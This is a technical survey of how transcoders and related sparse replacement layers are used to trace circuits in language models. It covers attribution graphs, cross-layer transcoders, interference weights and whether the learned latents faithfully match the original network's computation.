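In a blind case study, the researchers try to work out what activates a latent without seeing the text of any prompt. They may trace connections between latents on inputs where the latent is active and use any de-embedding. They look at the texts only after committing to a hypothesis.

One case study examined latent 355 in layer 8, chosen because it was 300th in the list of latents active often enough to study. On the first input, its activation was 11.91 at the 37th token, and the search found contributions from that token and several before it. At token 37, the contribution came through two first-layer latents whose de-embeddings are semicolons. Token 36 contributed through a latent for years such as 1973 and 1967, token 35 through the surname latent in layer 6, and token 31 through a latent for an opening parenthesis. A parenthesis, a surname, a year and a semicolon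 suggest an academic citation. The contributions on a second input were similar, and included a small one from a latent for words such as "Retrieved", "Neuroscience" and "Springer".

The guess was right about the texts that activate the latent most strongly. The latent also responds, more weakly, to semicolons in parentheses that have nothing to do with citations. The researchers had traced only strong activations, so their hypothesis was too narrow.

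They identified five of the nine latents in the full set correctly and two mostly correctly, and failed on the other two. One of the latents they failed to identify responds to economic statistics. It depends on the general subject of the surrounding text, which may be harder to recover from a few strong paths than a fixed sequence of tokens like the citation.

The studies are also not fully blind, because de-embedding comes close to revealing the text. If a first-layer latent for semicolons is active at token 37, for example, then token 37 is almost certainly a semicolon. But someone who recovered a few tokens this way would still need the later connections to know which of them mattered. Seven full or near successes out of nine is good evidence that the traced paths carry real information about when a latent is active. It is weaker evidence about the MLP, because the researchers formed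 hypotheses about the transcoder's latents and checked them against those same latents.

### The greater-than circuit

GPT-2 small usually completes "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a number above 37. Earlier researchers had found that the MLP in layer 10 is important for this ability. On a single prompt, Dunefsky and colleagues traced a path from latents in layer 10, through an attention head in layer 9, back to the starting year. This agreed with the earlier account.

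They then ran all 100 prompts with starting years from 1700 to 1799 and ranked the layer 10 latents by how much their activations varied. For the top three, they used the weights alone to calculate which starting years should activate each latent through the layer 9 head, and compared these with the ending years that the latent makes more likely. Broadly, each latent responds to a range of starting years and makes the years after that range more likely. The comparison between the two years comes from the combined effects of many latents that cover different ranges, not from any single latent.

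To test this, they switched off everything in layer 10 except the top few latents, and did the same with the layer's neurons. With fewer than 24 units, the latents did better than an equal number of neurons at making valid years more likely than invalid ones. Adding the 24th latent, number 5315, made performance drop sharply. This latent raises all ending years by about the same amount, so it doesn't help separate valid years from invalid ones. Ranking the latents by variance did not predict the drop.

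The result favours transcoders for small circuits, where they are most useful to a human reader. Neurons have an advantage for the largest circuits, since keeping all of them reproduces the layer exactly, while a transcoder always leaves some error. Because the attention weights are held fixed, the circuit doesn't explain how the model comes to attend to the first year.

### Skip transcoders

A transcoder with 32 active latents can add only 32 write directions to its output, while the MLP layer it imitates may use all 768 dimensions of the residual stream at once. Much of what an MLP does may also be close to linear and needed on nearly every token, in which case the transcoder has to use some of its active latents for that part each time.

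The skip transcoder, which Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose introduced in 2025, removes part of this burden with one extra matrix $S$ that runs from input to output:

$$f(x) = W_{dec}\,z(x) + S x + b$$

The bias $b$ is a constant. The unit of explanation is still a latent with one read direction and one write direction. Adding $S$ improves the fit because $S$ can handle whatever part of the layer is the same linear operation on all inputs, and Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose found that the latents were no less interpretable. $S$ adds relatively few weights, about 10 million on top of 604 million in the largest example that Oldfield and colleagues give.

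The skip connection preserves the separation into fixed and varying factors. A signal that passes through $S$ from an earlier latent to a later one has strength $z_i\,(e'^\top S\,d_i)$, and the second factor depends only on weights. But $S$ is a dense matrix that acts on every token, and the latents omit whatever it computes. A researcher who reads only the latents will therefore understand less of the layer than the improved fit suggests.

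### Sparse mixtures of linear transforms

Adding a new type of unit can also address a deeper limit of transcoders, that each latent always writes the same direction. Anthropic researchers found that transcoders represented addition as a lookup table, with latents for single facts such as "6 + 9 ends in 5". The model may instead arrange numbers geometrically, so that one simple operation covers many sums. Suppose it places the ten digits around a circle, 36 degrees apart. Adding 3 then rotates any digit by 108 degrees, and ten such rotations cover every pair of digits. A latent that writes a fixed direction can't perform a rotation, so a transcoder needs up to 100 latents, one for each pair.

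Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, a preliminary update from 2025, therefore make the unit a whole linear operation. Their model, called a MOLT, computes

$$f(x) = \sum_t \phi(e_t \cdot x - b_t)\; U_t V_t\, x$$

The gate $\phi(e_t \cdot x - b_t)$ depends on the input's component along one direction and controls whether and how strongly transform $t$ applies. The transform $U_tV_t$ is a product of two narrow matrices, so its rank is low. In the addition example, a gate could detect "+3" and its transform could perform the rotation. Barez and colleagues describe this as a shift from extracting features to extracting transformations.

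On the middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, MOLTs did best when they mixed transforms of rank 32 to 512, with twice as many transforms each time the rank halved. For a given number of active units, even the smallest MOLTs had lower error than transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much computation, the largest of which had about 10 million latents.

That comparison somewhat favors MOLTs. Lindsey and colleagues matched the total number of weights but counted each active transform as one unit, although a rank-512 transform contains as many rank-one pieces as 512 latents. An explanation with 20 active transforms may therefore be far harder to read than one with 20 active latents.

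A second test is more relevant to whether either model computes as the MLP does. Lindsey and colleagues compared each model's slopes, meaning how much each output changes with a small change in each input, with those of the original MLP. This checks more than the training loss does, because a model could match the MLP's outputs on every training text and still respond differently to a small change in the input. On an 18-layer model, MOLTs matched the MLP's slopes substantially better than transcoders with the same number of active units, and larger transcoders matched them less well than smaller ones. The transcoder's design is part of the reason. Each active latent contributes a single rank-one matrix to the table of slopes, so a transcoder with 32 active latents has a table of rank 32 at most, even if the MLP's table has a higher rank.

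It is easier to tell when a transform is active than what it does. Some gates respond to full stops and others to Spanish text. To find out what the transforms do, Lindsey and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual stream before and after the layer and measured which SAE latents each transform connects. The raw connection strengths were hard to interpret, probably because of interference. Traces on particular prompts worked better and revealed some transforms with clear roles. Others looked redundant, such as a "France" transform that carries a "France" latent's influence to a "Paris" latent.

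The need for those SAEs is a drawback for work that starts from circuits. A researcher can follow a transcoder latent's write direction to the next layer, and so infer features from the circuits alone. A transform's computation may be closer to the network's own, but a transform has no fixed write direction, and Lindsey and colleagues say that transforms should be studied together with a separate method for finding features.

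### Mixture of Decoders

Oldfield and colleagues arrived at a similar design independently, with the aim of keeping a layer accurate enough to replace the original. Their Mixture of Decoders has tens of thousands of linear "experts", of which only $K$ are active on each token:

$$f(x) = \sum_n a_n(x)\, W_n^\top h(x), \qquad W_n = D\,\mathrm{diag}(c_n)$$

Here $h(x)$ is a dense vector with as many hidden units as the original MLP has neurons, and a separate gate computes the weights $a_n(x)$, almost all of which are zero. All the experts share one matrix $D$, and expert $n$ has only its own vector $c_n$, which rescales the coordinates of the output. For GPT-2 small, 21,490 experts take about 19 million parameters this way. Giving each expert its own full matrix would take about 51 billion, which is impossible in practice.

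Because the experts share the matrix $D$, their sum simplifies to the entrywise product $(C^\top a) * (D^\top h)$, where the rows of $C$ are the vectors $c_n$. Suppose $D^\top h$ is $(2, -1, 3)$ and two experts are active, one with weight 1 and vector $(1, 1, 0.5)$, the other with weight 0.5 and vector $(2, 2, 1)$. The weighted sum of their vectors is $(2, 2, 1)$, so the output is $(4, -2, 3)$. As long as $c_n$ contains no zeros, each expert's matrix has the same rank as $D$, and the output isn't confined to $K$ directions as a transcoder's is.

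Oldfield and colleagues compared the new layer with transcoders and skip transcoders on four models of up to 3 billion parameters, using the same number of weights for each method. Models with the new layer had a lower next-token loss at every level of sparsity, and the layer's reconstruction error was up to ten times smaller. Single experts predicted properties such as the topic of a news article about as well as single transcoder latents did. When the researchers amplified one expert at a time while the model wrote, the texts were about as coherent, and shared a theme about as clearly, as with transcoders.

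A Mixture of Decoders gives up some interpretability for its accuracy, and these tests don't measure that loss. Transcoders make the hidden layer sparse so that a person can read it. In a Mixture of Decoders, $h(x)$ is an ordinary dense layer with the same kind of entangled thresholds that made the MLP hard to understand, and every expert uses all of it. The gate shows which experts rescale the output and by how much, but not how the output they rescale was computed. Training also tends to produce one expert that is active everywhere and performs a common base operation, much like the skip matrix. MOLTs avoid the dense hidden layer and give each transform its own weights. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that this leads to narrower and more interpretable roles, though they hadn't compared the two designs directly.

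### Why sparse functions fit at all

A sparse layer can replace a dense MLP, which is somewhat surprising. *Secret mixtures of experts inside your LLM* (Boix-Adsera, 2025) attributes this partly to the inputs. The paper studies mixtures of experts, which are layers made of many small MLPs, with a router that selects a few of them for each token. It proves that if the inputs are Gaussian noise, such a mixture can't approximate even a layer that copies its input, unless it has very many combinations of experts or at least half as many active neurons as the input has dimensions. But if each input combines a few directions from a large, nearly perpendicular set, a sparse mixture can approximate any linear layer.

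Experiments on the middle MLPs of three small language models fit this account. On activations from real text, mixtures with up to 100,000 experts captured more of the MLP's output than dense networks with the same number of active neurons. Most of this advantage disappeared on Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance as the activations. The MLP's weights were the same in both cases, so the sparsity must depend on the text as well as the layer.

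If an MLP layer only copies its input, so that $\mathrm{MLP}(x) = x$, the transcoder's loss is exactly that of an SAE. Training would still produce thousands of sparse latents, perhaps with clear meanings, even though the layer does nothing to its input.

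## How are circuits traced through a whole model with transcoders?

The searches in the previous section explained one latent at a time. In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic extended this approach to a whole model, so that one diagram shows the path from the words of a prompt to the next token. In one example, an 18-layer research model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The group is fictional, so the model has to build the acronym from the words in the prompt.

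### Cross-layer transcoders

The method begins by training a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Each CLT latent reads from the residual stream at one layer, as an ordinary transcoder latent does, but it has a separate write direction for the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. The prediction for the MLP at layer $\ell$ adds up the contributions of all latents that read at or before that layer:

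$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Here $a^{\ell'}$ holds the activations of the latents that read at layer $\ell'$. The activation function, JumpReLU, keeps a latent at zero until its input passes a learned threshold. Training minimises the squared error summed over all layers, plus a sparsity penalty. The largest CLT for the research model had 10 million latents, with about 88 active per token, and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. A CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million latents, with 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7%.

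Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) give shorter explanations than per-layer transcoders because each latent can write to multiple layers. Models often amplify the same information in layer after layer, and per-layer transcoders need a new latent each time. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders produced a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen latents, which the CLT replaced with latents in layer 1. The average path on that prompt was 3.7 steps with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with the CLT. But if the original model does amplify the signal step by step, the shorter path misdescribes it. Some researchers also argue that training generally pushes CLTs to learn unfaithful circuits.

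### From the replacement model to a graph

A replacement model uses the CLT's predictions in place of the outputs of all the MLPs. Ameisen and colleagues tested one on prompts where the original model's top prediction was correct but had a probability below 80%. The two models agreed on the next token half the time. This agreement is too low for the replacement model to explain particular outputs, and errors in early layers make errors in later layers worse.

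They therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt. They run the original model once, record its attention patterns and normalisation scales, and hold both fixed. They also record the CLT's error at each layer and token position and add it back as a constant. For example, if an MLP's output was $(5, 1)$ and the CLT predicted $(4, 1.5)$, the error term is $(1, -0.5)$. The error terms guarantee that the local replacement model's output matches the original's exactly on that prompt, so the match isn't evidence that the two models compute the output in the same way, and the two may respond differently if anything changes.

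With those values fixed, the direct effect of one active latent on another's input is linear, and an attribution graph records all these effects. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active latents at each position, the error terms and the likeliest next tokens. The edge from latent $s$ to a later latent $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(d_s^{\ell}\right)^{\top} J_{\ell}\; e_t$$

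where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$, $d_s^{\ell}$ is its write direction at layer $\ell$, and $e_t$ is the read direction of $t$. $J_\ell$ is the fixed linear map that carries a signal from one latent to the other, along the residual stream and through any attention heads on the way. This is the attribution formula from the previous section, summed over the layers where $s$ writes before $t$ reads. The edges into a latent add up to its whole input. (Bushnaq and colleagues draw similar graphs with pieces of weight matrices in place of latents.)

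In the graph for the acronym, three main paths lead to "DAG", one each from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Attention heads carry information about each word to the last token, where it activates latents that favour the word's first letter in its correct position. These feed latents that favour "DA" followed by another letter, and then "DAG" itself. Latents for being inside an acronym and for an acronym that starts with N also support the answer. The word "National" has almost no influence on the answer in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect it mainly affects where the heads attend, which the graph can't show.

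### Pruning and testing the graph

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To prune them, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and scale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. A path's strength is the product of its scaled edges, and a node's influence is the sum of the strengths of all paths from it to the output. They keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the total influence, then the edges that account for about 98% of the influence in the remaining graph. This typically leaves one node in ten and one edge in 500.

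A pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes, which a person has to interpret. Three latents are active on "Digital", each for a different capitalisation or context of the word. Only the word's initial D matters here, so the researchers group the three by hand into a "supernode". They tried to automate this step, but no method produced all the groupings they needed.

The graph describes the local replacement model, so its predictions about the original model need testing. Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of every activation in a supernode, put the altered contributions into the original model, and measured the effect on later latents and on the output, keeping the attention patterns fixed. Suppressing the latents for each word weakened the latents for its initial, and suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the "DA" latents, as the graph predicts. The supernode for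 A in second place contains a single latent. Reversing the sign of its activation had little effect on the output, but multiplying the activation by −5 had a larger effect.

These tests are easier to pass than they look. With attention fixed, an experiment will almost certainly confirm a direct edge because it repeats the calculation that produced the edge, so only effects further down the path are informative. The researchers also chose, for each supernode, the range of layers where the intervention had the largest effect on the output. A broader check on 20 prompts avoided some of this selection. They switched off every latent in the graph and found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the influence the graph assigned to one latent over another and the measured effect. When they made the same change in the original model and the local replacement, the results were similar one layer later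 (a cosine similarity of about 0.8) but diverged considerably over further layers, so long paths deserve less trust than short ones.

### How much of the computation a graph covers

Error terms have no inputs and no interpretation, so a graph that relies on them explains little. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives exact definitions of two scores that measure how far a graph avoids them. Completeness is the average share of each node's input that doesn't come from error terms, with more weight given to nodes that have more influence on the output. The replacement score is the share of all influence on the output that starts from the prompt's tokens rather than from error terms.

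Suppose the output gets 80% of its input from one latent and 20% from an error term, and the latent gets 80% from a token and 20% from another error term. Completeness is 0.80, but the replacement score is $0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$, and another step with the same split would lower it to 0.51. The replacement score therefore tends to be higher when paths are short. This probably explains much of the gap between the CLT (0.61) and per-layer transcoders (0.37) on one of Anthropic's test prompts, "Examiner interviews are available via", where completeness was almost the same (0.80 and 0.78). Pruned nodes count as errors, so pruning more of them can lower completeness. On a second acronym prompt, the default pruning left 55 nodes and a completeness of 0.70, while keeping 236 nodes gave 0.87.

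Researchers outside Anthropic can now trace circuits with *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), an open library that works on models with up to 14 billion parameters. Hanna and colleagues gave Gemma-2 2B, a small open model from Google, the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is" and found latents for Texas on the path from "Dallas" to "Austin". They then multiplied the Texas latents by −4 and raised the California latents, found with a similar prompt about Oakland, to ten times their original activation. The top answer changed from Austin (44% probability) to Sacramento (30%). This is good evidence that the model identifies the state as an intermediate step, though the large multipliers suggest that the latents capture only part of that step.

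Training the CLT takes the most compute. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) also offer an open library for this step, which they used to train a CLT with about a million latents for the open model Llama-3.2-1B in 17 hours on eight H100 GPUs. For this model and GPT-2, they report replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95, with 70% to 80% of the variance in the MLP outputs explained. These scores are higher than Anthropic's, but the models and evaluations differ, so we can't conclude which CLTs are better. Draye and colleagues also tried optimizing the replacement score directly, but this made training unstable. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) includes trained CLTs for its Gemma 3 models.

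Circuit tracing can score well on average and still fail completely on a particular prompt. Ameisen and colleagues scrambled the spelling and capitalization of a request for malware and gave it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so they couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal.

### What the frozen attention patterns leave out

The graph omits why a head attended where it did, which for some prompts is the whole explanation. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph shows nothing of interest except edges from the earlier "Sally" to the output. Earlier research on smaller models had already found the missing step, in which a head attends to a token that came after a previous "Aunt".

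The missing step is harder to guess in a multiple-choice question. Ameisen and colleagues asked the model what year World War II ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The graph traces the answer "B" to a latent that is active after "(B)" on the correct option, but it doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. The researchers found three latents by hand that seem to mark the correct option, and interventions confirmed that these matter. They could only conjecture how the latents direct attention.

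A head's attention score depends on a pair of positions, so explaining it means considering pairs of latents, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of latents. One response is to replace the attention layers with sparse units too. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring latents and graphs, now offers graphs built this way by the OpenMOSS project for the open model Qwen3-1.7B. They trace which positions each attention unit attends to and what it copies.

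Attribution graphs also leave out latents that are inactive because others suppressed them. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" latents, and latents for well-known people suppress them. To explain why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, we need to know why the "can't answer" latents are inactive, but the graph doesn't include them unless a researcher already suspects their role and adds them.

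### Sharing the sparsity budget among layers

The JumpReLU recipe controls the number of active latents only through a penalty, so reaching a target number can take several training runs. A simpler rule keeps the $k$ largest latents in every layer, but some layers are much harder to approximate than others. When Zhuo and colleagues kept ten latents per layer in Qwen3-8B-Base, about 5% to 12% of the variance was left unexplained in the first few layers and over 40% in layers 15 to 19.

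Their alternative, Cross-Layer TopK, pools the latents of all 36 layers and keeps the 360 with the highest scores for each token. A latent's score is its activation multiplied by the combined length of its write directions, which measures how much it would write in total. The table compares Cross-Layer TopK with the two older rules, using 100 prompts for the graph scores.

| Rule | Active latents per token | Variance unexplained | Replacement score | Completeness |
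|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| Ten per layer | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

Training shifted latents toward the middle of the model, with an average of 14.4 in layer 16 and 0.9 in the last layer. Reconstruction improved in 27 layers and got worse in the last nine. The gain over using ten latents in every layer is modest, but the comparison is clean because only the selection rule differs. The comparison with JumpReLU is less informative because 41% of the latents in that CLT had stopped activating, compared with about 3% in the other two. The fixed total also allows a more efficient decoder, which made each training step 2.9 times as fast as with a standard implementation.

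### From one prompt to every prompt

An attribution graph explains one output, but the weights between latents are the same for every input. If a CLT latent $s$ writes at several layers before latent $t$ reads, their direct connection through the residual stream is

$$V_{st} = \Big(\sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} d_s^{\ell}\Big) \cdot e_t$$

This number is a virtual weight. Millions of latents share the stream, so many virtual weights are likely to be interference. Ameisen and colleagues found that many of the largest virtual weights for a latent that favours the names of games led to unrelated latents. In a larger sample, many of the very largest positive weights joined latents that were never active together in about 150 million tokens.

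One remedy is to adjust each weight according to how often its two latents are active together:

$$V_{st}^{\mathrm{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_t a_s]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\, V_{st}$$

Target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA) reduces even a large weight to zero if the two latents are never active together, which makes the game latent's list much easier to interpret. But the coactivation statistics can influence the ranking more than the weights do, so some connections with tiny virtual weights end up near the top of the list. TWERA also misses inhibition, because a latent that reliably switches another off is never active at the same time as it.

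Restricting the domain to two-digit addition worked better. Ameisen and colleagues considered only latents active on at least ten of the 10,000 possible problems, and most of the remaining connections made sense. For example, latents for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" both feed latents for a sum that ends in 5.

Training can also remove unwanted connections. A sparsely connected CLT learns a mask that sets most of its virtual weights to exactly zero, so two latents are connected either on every input or on none. In an early trial on Pythia-70M, fewer connections meant worse reconstruction, and many latents died, though many also died in ordinary training. With around 100 connections per latent, many latents and connections looked interpretable, but a latent with 100 inputs is still hard to explain. The trial also took its attention patterns from the original model.

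### Interference in a tiny language model

If two latents are never active together in a sample of text, a large weight between them looks like interference, but a larger sample might reveal a use for it. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) therefore used a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, which is small enough to measure the effect of single weights on its training loss. They trained a transcoder for its MLP and wrote out all of the roughly 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, latents and outputs.

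They measure two properties of each weight. Helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when they remove the weight, so a harmful weight has a negative value. Effectiveness is an estimate of how much the weight changes the output probabilities, whether for better or worse. If $a$ lists the weight's contributions to the scores of the possible next tokens and $p$ their probabilities, the effectiveness is

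$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Var}_p(a)\right]$$

If two tokens each have a probability of one half and a weight adds 1 to the score of one of them, the variance is 0.25 and the effectiveness is 0.125. A weight that adds 5 to the score of a token with a probability of one in a million has an effectiveness of only about 0.00001, because the other paths already make that token very unlikely.

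In one real case, the model is processing the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" and should predict "E" after "IN". But the largest direct weight from "IN" favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight affects the output, it makes the prediction worse. Its effectiveness is about a thousandth that of the most effective weights from "IN", and sorting by effectiveness moves "E" up to second place. The weight connects the token directly to the output, bypassing the transcoder, so a badly trained transcoder can't be the cause.

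Large weights can be helpful. For example, the largest weights of a latent that responds to Chinese text favour the Chinese full stop and the bytes that begin Chinese characters. Filtering by effectiveness is imperfect. The most effective weights are helpful, but helpful and harmful weights are mixed together at moderate levels of effectiveness.

Removing the least effective 70% of the weights raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. But the remaining 15% of the 331 million weights is still about 50 million, 17 times the number of parameters in the original model. Nearly half of the weights in a random sample were helpful on average, though a small fraction of them provided most of the total benefit. Turner, Wu and Batson conclude that a better filter won't be enough and that a readable description probably needs different units. For example, one rule about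 a whole part of speech might replace thousands of separate connections between tokens. Their model is tiny, but the result suggests that removing interference wouldn't be enough to make a transcoder's weights simple to read.

### Inferring what a latent means from its weights

Some latents are easy to interpret from their weights despite the interference. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, automate the de-embedding that Dunefsky and colleagues did by hand and add a check. Their method, WeightLens, finds the tokens whose embeddings match a latent's read direction unusually well. It then adds the tokens that describe earlier latents with unusually strong connections to this one. The check runs the model on each candidate token alone and keeps only the tokens that activate the latent.

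One latent in layer 18 of Gemma-2 2B responds to the word "all", and its top tokens include "All", "all" and "ALL". A latent in layer 20 responds to the same word because it has an extremely strong connection from the layer 18 latent, but its own top tokens are "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", none of which activates it. WeightLens can still find the right description through the earlier latent, and the check removes the three unrelated tokens.

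The check also rejects many words that correctly describe a latent. For example, a layer 3 latent responds to Python code for drawing plots, and its weights connect it to an earlier latent for words such as "plots". But "plots" alone doesn't activate it, so WeightLens discards the word. It keeps "receptor", which appears often in the texts that activate the latent most strongly, but the description is only partial. WeightLens produced descriptions that passed the check for 58.8% of latents in GPT-2, 32.7% in Gemma-2 2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. When a language model graded the descriptions of these latents, WeightLens did about as well as methods that collect activating text, or better.

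For latents that depend on context, Golimblevskaia and colleagues use a companion method, CircuitLens, which requires text. It traces an activation back through attention heads to the earlier tokens that contributed to it, hides the other tokens, and groups the examples by the circuits that activated the latent. A language model then describes each group. One layer 12 latent is active on many different nouns with no obvious pattern. The tokens that contribute to it are words such as "the", "this", "former" and "latter", or an earlier mention of the same thing, so the latent seems to respond to things the text has already introduced. Looking at a latent's effect on the output also helps explain it. For example, a layer 21 latent is active on the word "on" and on certain verbs, but its main effect is to produce phrases such as "the basis of" and "based on".

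CircuitLens used 24 million tokens of text to produce descriptions competitive with those older methods produced from 2.3 billion. None of the methods predicted well how changing a single latent affects the model's output. Golimblevskaia and colleagues attribute this to redundancy, since many latents contribute to the same result and changing one rarely makes much difference.

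## Do transcoder features correspond to parts of the original network?

Training compares a transcoder with its MLP only on their outputs, so the transcoder may compute those outputs differently, just as two sorting programs can return the same list by different steps. An informal research note, *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025), uses the term "mechanistic faithfulness" for how well an explanation describes the computation the network performs, beyond reproducing its output.

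### How a transcoder can memorise what its model doesn't

Olah's toy model is a layer that computes the absolute value of each number in a list. This takes two ReLU neurons per number, since $|x_i| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$. A transcoder trained on random sparse lists learns almost exactly these neurons. When Olah made the list $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \ldots)$ account for about 5% of the training data, the transcoder learned an extra latent that detects and outputs $p$ as a whole, which no part of the original layer does. Processing $p$ with latents that match the original neurons takes three active latents, while the memorised version takes one, so memorising lowers the sparsity penalty.

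The two methods give the same output on $p$ but different outputs close to it. Suppose the extra latent computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(p \cdot x - 2)$ and writes that multiple of $p$. On $p$, the dot product is 3, the latent is 1, and the output is correct. If the first entry rises to 1.1, the layer returns $(1.1, 1, 1, 0, \ldots)$ but the latent returns $(1.1, 1.1, 1.1, 0, \ldots)$. The two therefore have different slopes at $p$, and when Olah added a penalty for any mismatch between the transcoder's Jacobian and the layer's, the memorised latent disappeared.

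Olah doesn't recommend matching the Jacobian exactly in real networks. If a feature is spread over ten neurons that also serve other features, the Jacobian should contain one large component for that feature and nine small by-products that a good explanation doesn't need to reproduce.

### Do cross-layer transcoders skip steps?

An ordinary transcoder can diverge only so far from the original network, because it must predict one layer's output from that layer's actual input with a single nonlinearity. A latent in a cross-layer transcoder can write to later layers without reading anything computed in between. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) argues that the usual training encourages such latents to bypass intermediate steps.

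The argument starts from a network with two MLP layers whose weights the researchers set by hand. It takes four inputs, each 1 or −1, and determines whether $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ also differs from $d$. The first layer has four neurons:

$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

The second layer has one neuron, $i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$. For the input $(1, -1, 1, -1)$, both $e$ and $g$ are 1, so $i$ is 1. If only one pair differs, $e+f+g+h$ is 1, so $i$ is 0.

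A CLT trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced both layers perfectly without ever activating a second-layer latent. Eight first-layer latents acted as a lookup table. Four of them activated on the four inputs whose answer is 1 and wrote that answer directly, and the other four activated when a pair matched. Per-layer transcoders were just as accurate and kept the second step. Erasing $e$ before the second layer uses it changes the original network's answer for $(1, -1, 1, -1)$ from 1 to 0, but the CLT's prediction stays at 1 because its first-layer latents have already written the answer.

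The sparsity penalty only weakly discourages this shortcut. It usually multiplies a latent's activation by the length of all its write directions joined into one vector. A latent that writes with length 1 at each of four layers has a joined length of $\sqrt{4} = 2$, so its penalty equals that of two single-layer latents with the same activation and write length, even though it replaces four. If training instead fixes the number of active latents, extra write directions add no penalty.

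One commenter objected that a single layer could compute this function, so a one-step account might be harmless. Lange, one of the researchers, replied that a CLT is meant to show how the original model solved the task, and the original took two steps. Another commenter cared about unfaithfulness only where it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs. Lange thought this was worth testing but considered faithfulness the stronger requirement, since two different methods of multiplication agree on every input. The example of the erased value of $e$ addresses much of the second commenter's concern, because the CLT wrongly predicts the result of an intervention there.

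The evidence from language models is weaker because nobody knows their true circuits. In GPT-2 small, a CLT often had more than three times as many active latents in the first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders trained jointly in the same way had similar numbers throughout. The researchers also studied how Gemma 2 2B continues the MIT software licence with "sell". Per-layer transcoders found latents for lists of present-tense verbs. These latents also activated on unrelated lists, and suppressing them changed the continuation to "selling". The CLT had no matching latents, and its graph suggested that the model had memorised the text. The researchers acknowledge that the CLT could be right here and the per-layer transcoders wrong.

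Later results support part of the argument. When Zhuo and colleagues let a CLT for Qwen3-8B-Base distribute its active latents freely across layers, layer 3 received 13.8 per token, more than would be expected from its low reconstruction error. They attribute this to the extra write directions of early latents, which don't add to the number of active latents. But the allocation peaked in the middle layers, so the heavy concentration in GPT-2 small's first layer doesn't hold for all models.

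### Matching latents to neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski's *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* measured how often transcoder latents relearn the network's own neurons, using 13 open transcoders on Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 27 billion parameters.

These models use gated MLPs, which complicates the matching. A gated neuron takes two readings of its input, $g = w_{gate} \cdot x$ and $u = w_{up} \cdot x$, and its activation is $\sigma(g)\,u$, where $\sigma$ is close to zero for very negative numbers and close to $g$ itself for large positive ones. A strongly active neuron therefore computes roughly $g \times u$, and its slope with respect to the input is about

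$$u\,w_{gate} + g\,w_{up}$$

When the two readings are similar in size, this slope points along $w_{up} + w_{gate}$ if $u$ is positive and along $w_{up} - w_{gate}$ if $u$ is negative. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore treat each neuron as two units, one for each sign of its activation.

They then compare directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. A latent counts as neuron-matched if its read and write directions both have a similarity above a threshold, usually 0.6 or 0.7, with those of the same neuron. In most of the transcoders the matched latents form a distinct cluster, which makes the threshold less arbitrary. A neuron's activation also predicts very well when its matched latent will be active, although the latent is active only about a third as often as the neuron.

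The table gives results for Gemma 3 transcoders with 262,144 latents, two thirds of the way through each model, at a threshold of 0.6.

| Model | Share of latents matched to a neuron | Share of latent activations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% |

The second column is much higher than the first because matched latents are active more than ten times as often as the others. This probably also explains why the results seem to conflict with *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). In that paper, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues found that most transcoder latents have no similar neuron, and suspected that transcoders invent features. They counted latents, and Shabalin and Piotrowski's results agree with theirs by that count.

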